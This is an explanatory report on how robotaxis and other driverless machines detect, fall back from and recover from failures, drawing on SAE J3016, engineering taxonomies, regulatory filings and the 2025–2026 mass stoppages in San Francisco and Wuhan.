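# How autonomous vehicles and robots handle failure in public spaces

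## What is a driverless machine supposed to do when something goes wrong?

Driverless machines travel through public places with nobody on board who is ready to take the controls. The best known are robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver. Delivery robots, drones and uncrewed ships raise many of the same problems. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), Waymo alone had 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026 and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

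When an ordinary car breaks down or meets a closed road, the driver works out what to do. A driverless car needs a procedure, which usually has four steps. The vehicle detects a problem. It falls back, usually by slowing down and stopping. It requests help from a person working remotely. Then it recovers, either by driving on or by being towed away.

Most of the vocabulary for this comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a classification by the engineering society SAE International that engineers call J3016. It imposes no requirements. J3016 defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what is there and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

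Nearly all such systems work only within an operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds, road types and times of day their makers designed them for. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A robotaxi's domain is far wider but still limited.

### One blocked lane, from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a city street and a large dark object appears in its lane. J3016 contains almost exactly this case. The vehicle's software classes the object as too big to drive over, and the vehicle stops. It sends a request to a remote assistant, a person who can look through its cameras. The assistant sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

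When a Waymo vehicle encounters an odd arrangement of traffic cones, which might mean a closed lane or a shifted one, it can request help from a person through a series of questions and answers (Waymo, 2024). The person sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D rendering of what the vehicle has perceived, and can rewind the video to see how the situation developed. Waymo says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of such situations without assistance, sometimes because the surroundings change while the vehicle waits.

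Nothing in either vehicle had broken. When the problem is inside the machine, engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, take the terms fault and failure from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, and a failure is the end of some intended behaviour because of a fault. An error is the wrong internal state that a fault produces, which can then lead to a failure. A corroded connector on a radar sensor is a fault. If the radar then reports an empty road where a van is standing, the vehicle's internal picture of the street contains an error. If the vehicle halts because its radar and cameras disagree, the passengers and the drivers behind it see a failure. A second radar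 might have prevented the failure despite the fault, which engineers call fault tolerance.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might have to abort a trip and sorted them into three groups. The largest group covers trouble inside the operational design domain, such as a crash, a failed power supply, a lost radio link, a local fog bank or roadworks with special signals. The second covers reaching the edge of the domain, and the third covers anything the designers did not consider. They studied privately owned cars, but most of the list applies unchanged to robotaxis.

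Fallback is the general term for the response. Under J3016, it is needed when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. For a vehicle without a driver, the goal is always the minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that should reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches this condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which can be as short as braking to a stop in the lane or as long as driving back to the depot. In one J3016 example, a vehicle that suffers a failure in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

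The empty bag fits this scheme badly. The vehicle has not failed or left its domain, so strictly speaking nothing has triggered a fallback. It has stopped in a traffic lane to wait for advice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether such a stop should count as a minimal risk condition. The terminology may also change. A working paper for the United Nations regulation on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of its tables.

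Rule-makers have given much less thought to how a vehicle recovers than to how it stops. Kröger and Brettin reviewed European, German, Swiss and American rules and the main safety standards, and found no detailed specification of how a vehicle should leave a minimal risk condition. The European Union requires the vehicle's self-checks, or a person, to confirm that the cause of the stop has gone before the vehicle returns to traffic. If the cause persists, somebody has to remove the vehicle, but the rules they reviewed don't cover removal.

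### Who has to handle the fallback

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a competent human could drive). For failures, the most important difference is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and then the person is responsible for handling the failure. At level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over, so the system must reach a minimal risk condition on its own.

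A level 3 car may sometimes pull over by itself, but that does not make it level 4. SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), gives the example of a bridge with no shoulders. A car that can pull over only where there is a shoulder cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition, so it stays at level 3. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) also concludes that the two levels differ in who is responsible for the fallback, not in how well the car drives.

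Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat count as level 4. The label is less informative than it seems, because under J3016 the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do and isn't based on any measurement.

Even a level 4 system can lose the ability to perform its own fallback, for instance if the main power fails and then the backup does too. Some vehicles have a separate function that then brings the car to a controlled stop wherever it is. Although this can look the same as a minimal risk condition to the driver behind, J3016 classes it as a failure mitigation strategy because the automated driving system is no longer working by then.

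### A stopped vehicle and a safe one

"Minimal risk" does not necessarily mean "safe", though some official texts can be read that way. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) quote a regulation that describes the minimal risk manoeuvre as one "aimed at minimizing risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition".

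Stolte and colleagues argue that a safe state and a minimal risk condition must be kept separate. They define a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk, which implies a threshold above which society does not accept the risk. A minimal risk condition has no such threshold. It is the state the vehicle reaches after its safety mechanisms have acted, and the risk may still be too high. For example, a disabled car on a motorway may have no better option than to stop in its lane, which few people would call safe. Stopping may also be unsafe on city streets, where traffic is slower. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier work in which several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following vehicle's reaction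 time, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback can be unsafe.

The safe state is also the basis for defining terms that the industry had used loosely. Stolte and colleagues found that many papers on automated driving used "fail-safe" or "fail-operational" without defining the term, and that the existing definitions overlapped. Their new definitions are based on up to four questions about a system with a given combination of faults, *f*: is there a fault, does the system stay in a safe state, does it still do its job, and, if so, does it do the job as well as a fault-free system should? The second and third answers combine into one number, *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is safe and working, 0 if it is safe but has stopped working, and −1 if it is not safe.

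| Term | Fault present | *o(f)* | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | No | 1 | Nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | Nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | Has ceased its function |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Irrelevant |

The most important terms for a stranded robotaxi are fail-degraded and fail-safe. A car engine in limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. A robotaxi that parks and goes no further is fail-safe, provided that being parked there is a safe state.

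The terms apply to parts as well as whole vehicles, and a part can be rated differently from the vehicle it belongs to. One of the paper's examples is an automated vehicle with a separate emergency system called Safe Halt. The normal driving software plans both the ordinary route and an emergency path to a stopping place. Safe Halt checks the emergency path with its own obstacle detection, and a selector switches to that path if health data from the normal software indicate a problem. If faults leave the normal software able to manage only some trips, or only slower ones, the vehicle is fail-degraded. If no trip is possible but the software can still steer to a stop, the vehicle is fail-safe. If the software can no longer keep the vehicle safe, the software is fail-unsafe, with *o(f)* at −1, but the vehicle as a whole still scores 0 because Safe Halt can bring it to a stop.

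The label "fail-safe" holds only for a particular combination of faults, so makers would have to know every combination to apply it to an entire vehicle. Ten distinct faults already give 1,023 combinations. In the Safe Halt example, the researchers also presume that the stopping place is a safe state, and they write that proving this for a real operational design domain requires further research.

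### Advice from a distance, or control

The person who answers the vehicle's call can do one of two jobs. In remote assistance, as J3016 defines it, the person supplies information or advice while the automated driving system keeps performing the whole driving task. The advice may be as simple as "that is a bag" or as detailed as a new path around a construction site. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time and can overrule the system. J3016 does not count this as driving automation. The same company may use both. In another of the standard's examples, a campus delivery vehicle has a failure and parks at the roadside, and a remote driver then returns it to its yard.

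Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff do not directly control the cars. Some of them work about 8,500 miles away in the Philippines. By Waymo's count, about 70 were on duty at any given time in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles in the fleet. This ratio works only if most of the vehicles need no human help most of the time.

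If the radio link drops, a vehicle that was only receiving advice is still driven by its software, but a vehicle that was being driven remotely has lost its driver. Brettin and colleagues consider a robotaxi that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain, calls a person, and drives through under that person's guidance. If the connection fails halfway, the person can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the software is in a place it wasn't designed for. The vehicle may hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the next car runs into it. A vehicle that can ask for help therefore still needs a fallback that works without it.

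### Why a street is harder than a factory

An industrial robot usually works behind a fence. If something goes wrong, it stops, and the main loss is production for the company that owns it. The people nearby are trained employees who know where the stop button is.

No fence separates a driverless car from the other people on a street, who never agreed to be part of its operation. Stolte and colleagues point out that when a car pulls over after a fault, these people have to adapt, and they may be children, cyclists or drivers in a hurry. A halted car also occupies space that others may urgently need. Early on a Sunday in March 2026, during the response to a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo robotaxi that was picking up a passenger blocked an ambulance heading to the scene, Axios reported. In July, the US road-safety regulator raised concerns with developers about a history of impeding first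 responders, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

The engineering definitions capture this kind of harm poorly. Harm in ISO 26262 means injury to people or damage to their health, so a robotaxi that sits in front of a tram for an hour with its hazard lights on may satisfy every definition above. If it delays an ambulance, there is an injury to count, but the injured person is a patient who was never near the car. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes a similar gap in one of the safety documents it reviews, where the definition of an accident includes loss of service but does not explicitly cover costs that fall on outsiders. German law goes further. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), it requires the operating company's technical supervisors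 to have a vehicle removed immediately if its stop endangers road safety or the flow of traffic. The review objects that every such stop leaves some risk, so the rule, read literally, would forbid automated vehicles altogether.

All of this and most of the definitions concern one vehicle at a time, but in San Francisco and in Wuhan, many robotaxis stopped at once. Kröger and Brettin limit their analysis to single private cars and mention the fleet problem only in their closing lines, where they note that a road shoulder with room for one stranded vehicle may not have room for several.

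## What happened when whole fleets of robotaxis stopped at once?

The problem dates back to at least 2022. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors then owned, lost the connection between its servers and its cars in San Francisco on 18 May of that year and again on 28 June. In June, nearly 60 vehicles stopped, and the disruption lasted about 90 minutes.

More mass stoppages followed in San Francisco in December 2025, in Wuhan in March 2026, and in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026. The December stoppage is by far the best documented, because a state regulator asked for figures and both Waymo and the city replied in writing.

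### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a fire at a substation belonging to PG&E, the local power company, cut electricity to nearly one-third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. The city's Department of Emergency Management advised people to stay at home.

Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns, but a vehicle sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits at the junction until somebody answers. Waymo (2026) described the day of the outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that issues permits for robotaxi passenger services. Some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the vehicles had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm the company started calling some cars back to the depot, but only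 because the power had failed at its own facilities. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and the remote assistants fell behind. Some vehicles waited at dark junctions for a reply while traffic built up around them.

Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and tried to park its vehicles or get them back to the depot faster. Fortune (2025) reported that cars had stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that service resumed on Sunday evening. A few areas that still had no power waited longer.

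829 Waymo vehicles were in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", and in over 96% of these the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the vehicle, although Waymo notes that some of these vehicles were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, written just after the blackout, reports that the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

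Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. According to Waymo, many of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. A vehicle could also wait five minutes at a dark junction for an answer and then drive across, so it would appear in both totals.

### What a stoppage event counts

The commission created the "stoppage event" category in a 2024 decision on the data that robotaxi companies must report. A stoppage event is a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle "cannot proceed" without outside assistance, for example from a remote assistant. Each stop counts separately, so a car that gets stuck at three junctions in one evening produces three stoppage events.

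The widespread claim that 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled in the blackout is wrong. Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area at any point that afternoon and evening, so at most 829 could have stalled there. The error appears even in an official summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) of a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026, which describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. The average was just under two stops per vehicle, but Waymo did not publish how the stops were spread, so some cars may have stopped several times and others never.

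Waymo also objects to the metric itself, arguing that its total may include stops caused by erratic human drivers, congestion from the power cut, and routine situations such as a crowded merge or a wait behind another stationary vehicle. In 2024, when the commission was drafting the definition, Waymo made a related argument that nobody can be certain a vehicle needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each stop by hand.

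The objection is partly reasonable. Waiting two minutes behind a double-parked van is an ordinary part of city driving, and the stop may be counted if a remote assistant steps in during that time. Comparing the total with one from a normal Saturday would address this, but Waymo's filing doesn't include that figure. The company usually treats its stoppage data as confidential, and it described the December total as a voluntary, one-time disclosure.

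The metric can also understate the disruption. A stop of 110 seconds does not count, and a stop of three minutes counts the same as one of an hour, though the difference matters to a bus driver stuck behind the robotaxi. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone corrected them, but Waymo's reply contains no durations. It had also asked whether there were passengers in the stopped vehicles. Waymo answered with its general instructions to riders, who should stay seated with their seatbelts on but may use their own judgement about getting out. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, the company again declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

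The number of vehicles that somebody had to retrieve is more certain. SFCTA puts it at 63 or more, just under 4% of 1,593, which agrees with Waymo's percentage.

### What the city recorded

San Francisco's evidence is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself, the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. The agency acknowledges that this evidence is limited. City staff keep records to run emergency services, and on the night of the blackout that work took priority over documenting what the robotaxis did. It is also hard to separate the harm the vehicles caused from the harm the blackout would have caused without them.

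With those reservations, SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency counted several calls about the same vehicle as one incident and excluded general complaints that named no location. Most of the reports came through 311, the city's non-emergency line. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one vehicle, and the reports for a fifth mentioned emergency services.

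Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension prevented new pickups, but cars already on the street still had to park or return to a depot, some of them through streets where the traffic lights were out.

The fire department's dispatch records identify three cases in which a Waymo vehicle got in the way of an emergency response:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, two minutes after the call, and found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic. They had to spend time moving it so that more units could get in.
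- An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm for an address near Natoma Street and 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo vehicle stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and asked the company to move the car. At 5:55 they called again to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm firefighters went to a working fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo vehicle that was fully blocking Grant Avenue held up another one. The city had sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 and repeated it at 5:37. A dispatcher who had called the hotline to get the car removed was still on hold at 5:53.

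The substation case does not fit Waymo's account very well. It happened more than two and a half hours before requests surged, in the part of the afternoon when Waymo says its vehicles were having no notable trouble at dark signals. Waymo's statement can still be true, since a car can block a fire scene without being confused by a traffic light. But the backlog of requests cannot explain everything that went wrong that day.

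Calls to the hotline also tied up 911 dispatchers. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and most of those calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. SFMTA says something similar had happened on 8 June 2025, when five calls to the hotline took up 38 minutes without an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

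In seven of the 42 incidents, immobilised Waymo vehicles blocked Muni, the city's bus and tram network, and one Muni vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true number is higher, because control-room staff told the agency about more cases than anyone had written down.

Waymo and the city also disagree about how often emergency crews had to move the cars. Waymo knew of two instances, while city records show at least four, which SFMTA expects is a serious undercount. Both sides accepted at the hearing that the practice has gone too far. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, as saying that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

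Waymo apologised at the same hearing. It has since given its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they need to request confirmation less often. But in its January filing, it had told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue the regulator needed to address. SFMTA's figures make that hard to accept, even allowing for the blackout itself, and an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late is a safety issue regardless of the fleet's average performance.

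### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The internet company Baidu runs robotaxis under the name Apollo Go, and its biggest driverless operation in China is in Wuhan, a large city in the centre of the country. On Tuesday 31 March, people there began calling the police about Apollo Go cars that had stopped in the middle of the road and would not move. The first calls came at 8:57 pm, according to a police bulletin relayed by HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*.

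The usual figure for the Wuhan outage is at least 100 vehicles. It comes from a traffic police officer in a video by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police bulletin, as reported by HK01, mentions only "multiple" vehicles. Later estimates range from 80 to 100, in a commentary by the Chinese publisher 数智研究社, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), up to about 200, in a report by Carscoops (2026). Baidu gave no number, at least in the first weeks.

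It is also unclear what share of Baidu's Wuhan fleet stopped. Caixin Global (2026) puts the fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles, while the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports hundreds in the city and more than 1,000 across all of Baidu's markets. Depending on which figures are right, the stoppage may have affected a tenth of the local fleet or most of it.

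The Wuhan stoppage was frightening because some of the cars halted in the middle lane of the ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights, with fast traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but many passengers did not dare get out. Videos showed other drivers running into the back of stationary robotaxis. The police reported no injuries.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. According to his account in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the ride as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. HK01 gives times for what appears to be the same man's story. At around 10 pm, after nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the edge of the road. He stayed inside because he did not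 know where he could walk from there, and left at around 11 pm when the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. If he remembered the times correctly, his car had stopped well before the police received the first call.

Another passenger, a Ms Zhou, told Chinese media that she kept getting warnings of a problem and instructions not to open the door. Her car drove on for more than ten minutes and then stopped on an elevated road, where a passing traffic officer helped her out. Another passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner, and the screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered within seconds and told him he could leave. The system repeatedly cut off another passenger's SOS calls, and he rang customer service more than 20 times before he got through, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) by 凤凰网科技,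 the technology desk of the Chinese portal ifeng.

These are a handful of accounts, and people with a bad experience are more likely to talk to reporters. Still, the accounts are consistent on the main point: roadside help came late or never, and police ended the wait for some passengers.

On 1 April Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that it had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. The central government then stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, and did not resume until the summer. In July most of Baidu's Wuhan cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. Service resumed in early August, after about four months, in three districts away from the busy centre. In one of them, Caidian, customers could order a ride but waited a long time without being assigned a car.

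### What is known about the cause in Wuhan

The police issued their bulletin in the early hours of 1 April. They gave "system failure" as a preliminary judgement and said the investigation was continuing. The phrase could refer to a failure in the cars' software, Baidu's servers or the connection between them.

About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, a recorded message in the car mentioned a "network issue", and Apollo Go's customer service agents gave passengers the same explanation by phone. Customer service's job that night was to calm passengers, and its explanation is not an engineering finding.

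Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars had stopped at once, the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication with Baidu's back-end systems than a fault in the driving software. An unnamed industry source suggested to The Paper that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. By July, 数智研究社 was presenting the lost connection as fact without citing any official source.

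A very different explanation appeared about a month after the event. Carscoops, citing the business newspaper Nikkei Asia, reported an unnamed source's claim that Baidu's engineers had commanded the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters for the same claim but gives it much more weight, describing it as the conclusion of a preliminary investigation, with a final report due by the end of May.

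The two main theories are hard to combine, because a command to stop could reach the cars only if the connection was working when the engineers sent it. The passengers' accounts do not settle which theory is right. Lu's car drove to the roadside once the SOS system had responded, which suggests that its driving software was intact, but this fits either theory. Ms Zhou's car gave warnings for more than ten minutes before it stopped. That is hard to reconcile with a sudden order to halt, but it is one person's recollection of a stressful evening.

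On 2 April, staff at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities were investigating the root cause and would publish their findings. Five months later, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed since. The article cites no official finding beyond the original police bulletin. As of early September 2026, "system failure" appears to have been the only official explanation, so the story about the engineers is best treated as a serious but unconfirmed report.

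### San Francisco again, 4 July 2026

On Independence Day, the city sponsored a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 100,000 people packed the waterfront, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), which drew on New York Times reporting. Afterwards, they all tried to go home at once, and the crowd and unplanned road closures brought traffic to a halt around the Presidio, the large park at the southern end of the bridge.

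Waymo's vehicles were caught in this jam and made it worse. Videos in the local outlet Gazetteer SF show them standing in long lines, blocking the road and stuck in a roundabout. Some ran out of battery while waiting and sat in the road until tow trucks came. The lines of robotaxis held up private cars, shuttles and Muni buses, as The Frisc reported, and some people were stuck behind them for more than three hours.

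Reports differ on how many vehicles were involved, partly because they count different things. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), citing NBC News, reports at least a dozen stationary Waymo vehicles, the number visible in videos. KQED (2026) reports more than 30, all stuck in the show's only parking area, where they blocked parking for hours. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) refers to "dozens" that stalled in the gridlock and "several" that ran out of battery, so far fewer vehicles seem to have run out of battery than stalled. These figures come from press reports and videos, which are much weaker evidence than the filings about December.

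It is also unclear how much of the jam the robotaxis caused. Gazetteer SF calls them a key reason for it, but a crowd of that size would have caused bad traffic without them. The stronger criticism is that some of the vehicles on 4 July ran out of charge and had to be towed. In December, nearly all of the stopped vehicles could drive away once a remote assistant had responded or the traffic had cleared, but a remote assistant cannot move a car with an empty battery. The operating company can also see the charge falling long before a car stops.

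Afterwards, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary, citing both the blackout and the fireworks, and argued that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough."

The table sets out the triggers of the four events next to their scale and the longest delays on record.

| Event | Trigger | Vehicles | Longest reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, 28 June 2022 (Cruise) | Cars lost contact with the company's servers | Nearly 60 stopped | About 90 minutes |
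| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 (Waymo) | Power cut darkened traffic lights, and requests for confirmation outran the remote assistants | 829 in the area; number that stopped not published | Ambulance 40 minutes late; Muni vehicle held for 41 minutes |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 (Baidu) | Officially a "system failure"; lost connection and a stop command both reported, neither confirmed | At least 100 stopped | Passengers stuck for up to two hours |
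| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 (Waymo) | Holiday crowds and unplanned road closures, after which some batteries ran flat | From a dozen to "dozens" stopped | People stuck behind vehicles for over three hours |

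## How can a machine tell that it is in trouble?

The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan stopped, so everyone around them could see the problem, but a vehicle that does not detect a problem keeps driving. A vehicle has to detect trouble before it can start a fallback, call for help or recover, and no single detector covers every kind of trouble.

### What can trigger a fallback

Kröger and Brettin's three groups of reasons for aborting a trip can also be used as a list of things to detect. Failures inside the operational design domain include software errors, passengers who grab at the controls, short dead spots in radio coverage, flash ice, flooding, traffic jams and other people breaking the rules. Engineers can write a specific test for many of these because they know in advance what a low voltage or a lost signal looks like.

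When a vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions its makers specified, it may be unable to continue without breaking a traffic rule, its sensors may become unreliable, or the signs and markings may be wrong. To detect these problems, the vehicle has to compare present conditions with the specified ones.

Events that designers did not consider include hazards they could have foreseen but left out, hazards more severe than they assumed, combinations nobody imagined, and road changes since the last software update. Kröger and Brettin added this group to the usual two, failures and domain limits, partly because a passenger's careless behaviour fits neither. Designers cannot write a specific test for an event they did not think of, so only general detectors can help, such as one that responds to anything unusual.

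The line between the groups is not always clear. For example, poor road markings count as a failure inside the domain, while incorrect markings count as a domain limit. Companies also have a reason to describe an event as unforeseeable. Waymo calls such events "edge cases", but a federal regulator objected in a July 2026 letter, quoted by Small, that "emergency scenes are not rare".

### Dead software and faulty sensors

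A runtime monitor watches the system while it runs and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback if it detects a problem. The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* concludes that a single monitor has to watch the sensor data, the context, the flow of data between components, and the response time and outputs of the learned models.

The simplest check is whether a program is still running. The program sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. A watchdog timer counts down and starts again whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches zero, it restarts the program or triggers a fallback. Suppose the perception software sends ten heartbeats a second and the watchdog tolerates a gap of 0.3 seconds. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about four metres in that time. A shorter limit would shorten that distance but also cause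 alarms whenever the computer was briefly busy.

Heartbeats reveal crashed programs, cut cables and lost connections, but not a program that runs on schedule and produces wrong output. The watchdog needs its own hardware and power, or the fault that stops the program may stop the watchdog too.

A machine needs a second source of information to catch a wrong output. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes how the company's sensors complement each other. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures the shape of the surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. If the lidar registers a van where the radar registers an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. The vehicle cannot tell which from those two readings alone, but a third sensor may help it decide.

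Cross-checks between sensors miss some errors. Of these sensors, only the cameras can read the words on a sign, so if they miss "ramp closed", neither of the other sensors can catch the error. Cross-checks also fail when heavy snow degrades every sensor, or when all the sensors work but the software misinterprets their data.

Waymo's vehicles also have a separate onboard AI-based layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. This should catch bad plans. Whether it also catches a plan that would be good if the software had perceived the road correctly depends on how independent the layer's perception is, which Waymo does not specify.

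### Leaving the design domain

An operational design domain is a list of conditions, so a monitor can check it with rules. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side, and must meet four similar limits. The monitor reads the aircraft's position and orientation and rejects the image if any value is out of range. Engineers can verify and certify such a monitor because its rules are explicit.

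However, a monitor can check a rule only if it has data on the relevant conditions. The same design domain requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the researchers' data included no weather records, so their monitor ignored the weather. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines a similar problem for automated trucks that drive between depots. To argue that a truck leaves its domain safely, the manufacturer must show that the truck classifies the conditions correctly, recognises from them that it has left the domain, and then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. One indicator the paper suggests is how often the truck fails to detect snowfall. A truck that overlooks heavy snow would not recognise that it has left its domain, so it would not begin the manoeuvre.

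Newer AI models might supply some of the missing measurements. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) used vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to describe driving scenes in terms from ISO 34503, a standard for specifying design domains. The models had no additional training for the task.

A vehicle that leaves its domain without detecting it may drive on normally for some time. Brettin and colleagues point out that if something then breaks, nothing guarantees that the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Whether it can may be "a matter of luck", they write. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, such a vehicle is fail-unsafe. A vehicle near the edge of its domain may also cross the boundary back and forth many times without detecting it.

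Detection can also come too late to be much use. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo vehicle that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, it could not continue and stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck reported back pain. Checking the planned route against the vehicle's design domain before it reached the ramp could have prevented both the stop and the collision.

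### Getting stuck

A basic progress check raises an alarm if the vehicle has moved less than a few metres in a set time and no red light or queue explains the delay. The check does not depend on the cause of the problem, so it works even for events the designers never considered. The rules that Kröger and Brettin reviewed treat being "stuck" as a reason in itself for a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A progress check does not reveal why a vehicle is stuck, and it cannot easily distinguish a vehicle that can't work out how to proceed from one waiting behind a delivery van. It also covers only one vehicle at a time. In March 2026, people in Culver City, near Los Angeles, filmed Waymo vehicles getting stuck at the same right turn over several days, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. The cause was unknown. Each car could have detected its own delay, but somebody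 would have had to compare the records of several cars to see that they were all getting stuck at the same place.

A progress check is also blind to a vehicle that is moving smoothly along a road it should not be on.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Modern driving software consists largely of neural networks, which learn from examples. These networks tend to perform worse on inputs that differ from those examples, called out-of-distribution inputs. They can also assign very high confidence to wrong outputs, so their confidence scores alone are not enough to reveal the problem.

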